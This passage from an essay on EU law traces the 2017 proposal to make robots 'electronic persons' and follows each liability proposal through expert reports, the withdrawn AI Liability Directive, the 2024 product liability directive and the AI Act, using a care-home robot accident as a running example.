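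The third model was the trust, an English-law arrangement in which a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces this part of the letter. The signatories found trusts very complicated and thought they would not settle the question of liability, since a human trustee would still be responsible for managing the robot.

The letter's signatories rejected the company as a model because a robot has no human behind it, and they rejected the trust because a trust would still need a human to manage it. The second objection is strange, since they wanted humans to stay responsible. Together, the two objections amount to Nevejans's dilemma from 2016. The case for something like a trust is that it sets money aside for victims and gives them a human to sue. Koops and colleagues list trust funds among the non-human entities that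 the law already recognises. But Parliament's proposed compensation fund would also set money aside, without requiring the robot to be a person.

### Who would gain from it

"By adopting legal personhood, we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers", Nevejans told Delcker. Sharkey called the clause a "slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had accepted that legislators could make robots legal persons, but similarly warned that people would use robots to shield themselves from liability and that victims might have no effective way to hold the robots to account.

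Sharkey's account of the motive is doubtful. Delcker reported that some manufacturers supported personhood, but he did not name them, and Germany's engineering industry association, the VDMA, opposed it. Patrick Schwarzkopf, who ran the VDMA's robotics and automation department, said in June 2016 that electronic persons "could happen in 50 years but not in 10 years" (Fortune, 2016). He expected the plan to be very bureaucratic and to stunt the development of robotics.

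The danger doesn't depend on anyone's motive, though. If victims can claim only what is in the robot's account, the owner has a reason to keep the account small. If this limit also protects the producer, the producer has less reason to spend money on a robot that always slows down near people. A high compulsory minimum for the account would reduce the first problem, but then the owner might as well buy insurance.

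### Delvaux's reply

Delvaux answered the letter in a press release on 13 April 2018. Hansens reports in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that Delvaux said the experts had read only part of her report, which surprised her because some of them had apparently contributed to the work on it. She stressed that Parliament had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. She was right about that, and the signatories had made the clause sound closer to becoming law than it was.

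Her account of her own views is less convincing. She said she had preferred the risk management approach and cited paragraph 53 of the resolution, but MEPs had left the choice open there. Her draft had favoured strict liability and raised the idea of a responsible machine. She may have changed her mind while the committee was rewriting the text.

Delvaux was more tentative with Delcker. She said she was not sure that legal personality for robots was a good idea, but she was "more and more convinced" that existing law could not cope with self-learning machines, and she wanted every option considered. She also said that she had never meant to give robots human rights and that a robot would remain a machine with a human backing it. Leaders League's interview *There is no way a robot should be treated like a human* (2018), published a week later, makes the same point in its headline.

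The human backing is the difficult part of Delvaux's defence. If the care home backs the robot with all its assets, the visitor can recover as much as she would from the home under strict liability, and the robot's legal personality makes little difference. If the home backs the robot only up to €100,000, the visitor bears most of her losses. Delvaux's assurance that robots would not have human rights did not address whether the backing should be limited.

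She told Delcker that her main aim had been to start a public debate, and that it might end in "the conclusion that it is not a good idea". Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) gives the same account. A debate followed, but much of it was about whether robots should have rights, an idea MEPs had already dropped from the text. The signatories did not discuss compulsory insurance or the compensation fund, although either could have done more for the visitor than an electronic person with €100,000. The Commission's expert group on AI later advised against giving robots or AI systems legal personality, as Planète Robots (2019) reported.

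## The Commission's response and what became of each proposal, 2017 to 2026

The Commission first responded during Parliament's debate of 15 February 2017, before the vote. Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, spoke on behalf of Věra Jourová, the justice commissioner. He called Delvaux's report timely but would not commit to a law. According to the European Parliament's record, he pointed out that EU rules on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots or soon would. The Commission was also evaluating the 1985 product liability directive with new technologies in mind, and consulting companies and others on liability for autonomous systems. Moedas wanted more tests and data before anyone designed new rules. He did not mention the agency, the register or electronic persons.

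The Commission replied in writing on 16 May, exactly three months after the vote, which was the time limit the two institutions had agreed for such requests. According to *Cost of non-Europe in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Martens and Garrez, 2019), a study for the Legal Affairs Committee, the Commission agreed that robots could make it hard to prove a defect and to decide which company was liable, and that legal uncertainty might slow their spread. It undertook to assess whether legislation was necessary. Its more definite plans, according to National Law Review, concerned product liability and product safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding.

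The Commission accepted Delvaux's account of the liability problem but put off proposing a remedy. Under the agreement between the institutions, it was expected to make a proposal within about a year or give detailed reasons for not doing so, but *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) recorded in mid-2019 that no proposal had appeared.

Parliament's public consultation, which ran from February to the start of June 2017, gave the Commission little reason to act quickly. Martens and Garrez report that liability was by far the most urgent worry, with 51% of respondents strongly concerned about it and another 30% concerned. But respondents disagreed on whether the existing rules needed major changes, some changes or none. Around 60% opposed a special legal status for robots, and respondents generally saw no need for compulsory insurance or a compensation fund. The participants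 were self-selected, so the figures are a poor guide to public opinion, but they show that several of Parliament's options had little support among people following the subject.

### Two expert groups and a strategy

On 9 March 2018 the European Commission invited applications for two expert groups, one to draft ethics guidelines for AI and the other to help analyse problems with the existing liability rules. Nevejans's open letter reached the press on 11 April, two days after applications for the AI group closed. The Commission therefore did not set up the groups in response to the letter, though it may have affected what their members later wrote about personhood.

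The Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. It wanted to increase investment and the use of AI, prepare for changes in work and society, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. It proposed neither a liability law nor the legal personality for robots that Nevejans had feared. In an accompanying staff paper on liability, the Commission traced its own work on the subject to 2015. Delvaux's working group also dates from 2015, so it is hard to say that either institution prompted the other.

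Martens and Garrez compared the main options for Delvaux's committee in June 2019. They rated the legal feasibility of electronic personhood as low because they had not found a suitable legal basis for it. Sybe de Vries had raised much the same doubt in Utrecht. Martens and Garrez thought extending the 1985 directive would be easy, but they saw more promise in a separate EU framework designed for robots and AI.

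Their economic case for harmonised rules was weak. The study's headline figure is that EU output could be 0.04% higher in 2030, but this comes from a scenario in which the only effect of clearer rules is that companies do more research. In another, businesses adopt robots faster without investing more overall, and output is 0.11% lower and employment 0.37% lower. The study calls the overall effect highly uncertain.

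### The experts and Parliament drop the electronic person

The liability group published its report in November 2019. Agence Europe reported in *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments' regarding liability* that the experts found legal personality for robots unnecessary. They reasoned that the law can attribute any harm a machine does to an existing person or organisation.

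The group did want strict liability for technologies that operate outside private spaces and can typically cause significant harm. The operator would be liable, meaning the person who controls the risk and who benefits from the machine. Drones and driverless vehicles clearly fit, but a tray robot in a care home is a borderline case. The group also recommended compulsory insurance where harm might be frequent or severe, and it saw a use for compensation funds where a machine was uninsured or could not be identified. If a producer had failed to build in a suitable recording function, the victim would have less to prove. Most of these ideas had been in the 2017 resolution.

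Parliament took up the subject again after the 2019 elections, by which time Delvaux had left. On 20 October 2020 it adopted a second legislative initiative, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, drafted by the German EPP member Axel Voss. Parliament's summary gives the vote as 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions. MEPs now wrote that it was "not necessary" to give AI systems legal personality, because the harm they cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. In a separate resolution on intellectual property the same day, MEPs also advised against legal personality for AI.

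This time Parliament attached a complete draft law and made the choice it had left open in 2017. Operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable and have to carry insurance. The law would list all such systems, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months. For other systems, liability would still depend on fault, but courts would presume fault unless the operator proved it had taken proper care.

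The visitor with the broken hip would have benefited greatly if tray robots were on the list. If they were not, the care home could escape liability by showing that it had chosen a suitable robot, followed its manual and watched how it behaved. But operators of unlisted systems that repeatedly caused serious harm would be strictly liable. If the Commission then added such a system to the list, the listing would apply retroactively from the first proven incident of serious harm, so even the first victim could benefit.

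Under Voss's text, if an accident involved several operators, such as the care home and a company that ran the robot's software remotely, the victim could claim the full amount from any of them. Compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. In 2017 MEPs had left it unclear whether compensation for injuries could be capped at all. They also rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme, although the fund in Delvaux's draft would have drawn on private contributions.

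Parliament adopted a resolution on the ethics of AI on the same day. Delvaux's charter had been voluntary, but MEPs now asked for a binding regulation, with national authorities to supervise its application.

### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission began preparing a liability proposal in June 2021 and opened a public consultation that October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published results of the complementary impact assessment*. It proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022. The proposal cited Parliament's 2020 resolution but did not adopt strict liability. It kept national fault rules but made fault easier to prove.

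One was a duty to disclose evidence. If a victim had a plausible claim, a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to hand over relevant records. If the defendant failed to comply, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care, though the defendant could try to rebut this.

The other was a presumption about causation. Suppose the tray robot counts as high-risk and its manual requires weekly speed checks, but the care home's staff don't do them. The visitor would have to prove that the staff missed the checks and that the speeding robot injured her. If the missed checks were reasonably likely to have affected the robot's speed, the court would presume that they had, unless the care home showed otherwise.

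But if the staff had made every check, she would have had no claim against the home under this directive. The proposal addressed the difficulty of proving fault, whereas in 2017 the committee had worried mainly that a learning robot might cause harm without anyone being at fault. In September 2024 Parliament's research service recommended a wider scope and strict liability, as Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reported.

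The Commission instead announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement. CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules* also links the planned withdrawal to a lack of consensus. Voss, who was guiding the proposal through Parliament, opposed the decision, but the Commission went ahead later that year. It left open whether it would try another approach.

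In July 2025 the Legal Affairs Committee published *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study by Andrea Bertolini, the Pisa lawyer who had addressed the committee in 2014. Bertolini (2025) argued for strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. That would spare the visitor a dispute between the producer and the care home over who should have controlled the robot. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* reports that he found neither the withdrawn proposal nor the new product liability directive adequate for such systems. His proposal is close to the general rule in Delvaux's first draft, but it covers fewer machines and is much clearer about whom to sue.

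### The new product liability directive

The EU did complete its reform of product liability. Directive 2024/2853, adopted in October 2024, replaces the 1985 directive for products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the old rules, so if the care home bought its tray robot in 2016, the visitor could not rely on the new directive, no matter how recent her accident was.

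The new directive treats software as a product, whether it is built into a machine or supplied over the internet. It therefore covers a faulty diagnosis program, while Parliament's definition of a smart robot had left it unclear whether such a program would be covered. The main exception is free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially.

The visitor's claim against the producer would be much stronger for a robot sold after the changeover. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The producer also cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose later if the cause was software or an update under its control. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so the producer would find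 it hard to blame what the robot learned during its three months in the corridor.

She would also find it easier to get evidence. Once she had shown that her claim was plausible, the court could order the producer to disclose what it knew, as far as was necessary and proportionate. If the producer refused, the court would presume a defect. It could also presume a defect or a causal link if the robot was so complex that proof was excessively difficult and she had shown that the defect or the link was likely. The producer could still rebut these presumptions, and in most countries it could still argue that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect.

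The reform covers only claims against producers and others in the supply chain, so a claim against the care home still depends on national law. It also protects only natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. After the warehouse forklift accident, the injured delivery driver could claim under the directive, but the furniture dealer could not use it to recover the €300,000 he lost in stock.

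Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The court would have to apply existing national law and interpret it, as far as possible, in line with the directive.

### Safety rules in the AI Act

While the liability proposal stalled, the EU passed the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets requirements that companies must meet before and while they sell or use certain AI systems. The Act covers several of Parliament's 2017 proposals, but it does not cover who compensates a victim, which was the main subject of the request.

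The AI Act's definition of an AI system resembles Parliament's definition of a smart robot, since both include autonomy and make learning optional. But the Act does not require a physical body, and its wording follows the OECD's definition. The Act also creates an EU database in which providers register some high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Delvaux had wanted a register of individual robots that would show accident victims what money was available to compensate them. The database doesn't do this, and it leaves out systems that are high-risk only because they are safety components of products such as machinery.

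The Act's closest equivalent to the black box is a requirement that high-risk systems automatically record events while they operate. Parliament had also wanted a record of the logic behind each decision. The Act's requirement had been due to apply from August 2026 to some systems and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the part of the Act that contains it. Those dates could move to December 2027 and August 2028.

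The Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024 within its own digital department. The office is best known for supervising general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Delvaux had imagined a separate agency for robotics that would report to Parliament every year. MEPs asked for an independent AI office during the 2023 negotiations on the Act but did not get one.

### Influence and resemblance

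The table compares the proposals with what existed at the start of December 2026. It includes collective claims, although the plenary cut them from the resolution.

| Proposal | Outcome | Connection with the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Common definition of smart robots | AI Act defines AI systems instead | Resemblance |
| Register of advanced robots | Database of some high-risk AI systems | Resemblance |
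| Liability rule for robots | Product liability reform, but no EU strict liability for AI operators | Partial; the review had already begun |
| Compulsory insurance | No general duty for robots | Parliament asked again in 2020, for high-risk AI |
| Compensation fund | Not created | None |
| EU agency | AI Office within the Commission | Resemblance |
| Ethics code | Voluntary AI guidelines in 2019 | Mostly resemblance |
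| Black box | Event logs for high-risk AI | Resemblance |
| Collective claims | Directive on representative actions in 2020 | None; MEPs had cut the idea |
| Electronic personhood | Experts and later Parliament rejected it | Direct, but negative |

The clearest trail of documents from the 2017 resolution leads to the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed and later withdrew. Parliament cited the 2017 text in its 2020 resolution on liability, and the Commission cited the 2020 resolution when it proposed the directive. The 2017 resolution's connection to the successful reform of product liability is weaker. Moedas told MEPs the evening before the 2017 vote that the Commission was already evaluating the old product liability directive, so some reform might well have happened without them. Parliament may still have kept the subject on the agenda, and in 2020 it specifically asked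 the Commission to clarify whether digital products were covered and to consider easing the burden of proof.

The ethics guidelines of April 2019 and Delvaux's charter both emphasise human autonomy, the prevention of harm and fairness, but these principles were common in medical ethics long before either text and need not have come from the charter. In its *Call for a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the European Commission asked the group to build on work by its own ethics advisers and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, and did not mention the charter. Parliament did have some part in the background to the call, as the Commission's notice of the same day refers to a joint declaration on legislative priorities in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission had called for high ethical standards in AI and robotics.

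The directive on representative actions has the weakest link to the resolution. It lets consumer organisations and similar bodies sue on behalf of groups of consumers, including over defective products. The Commission proposed it in April 2018 as part of a general reform of consumer law, after the Volkswagen emissions scandal showed how hard it was for car owners in different countries to get compensation.

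Parliament's suggestion of electronic personhood drew much attention, and official bodies responded by ruling it out. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) observes that more recent reports, directives and declarations warn against treating AI as human. The liability experts might have considered legal personality without Parliament's suggestion, since lawyers had debated it for decades, but after February 2017 they could hardly leave it out.
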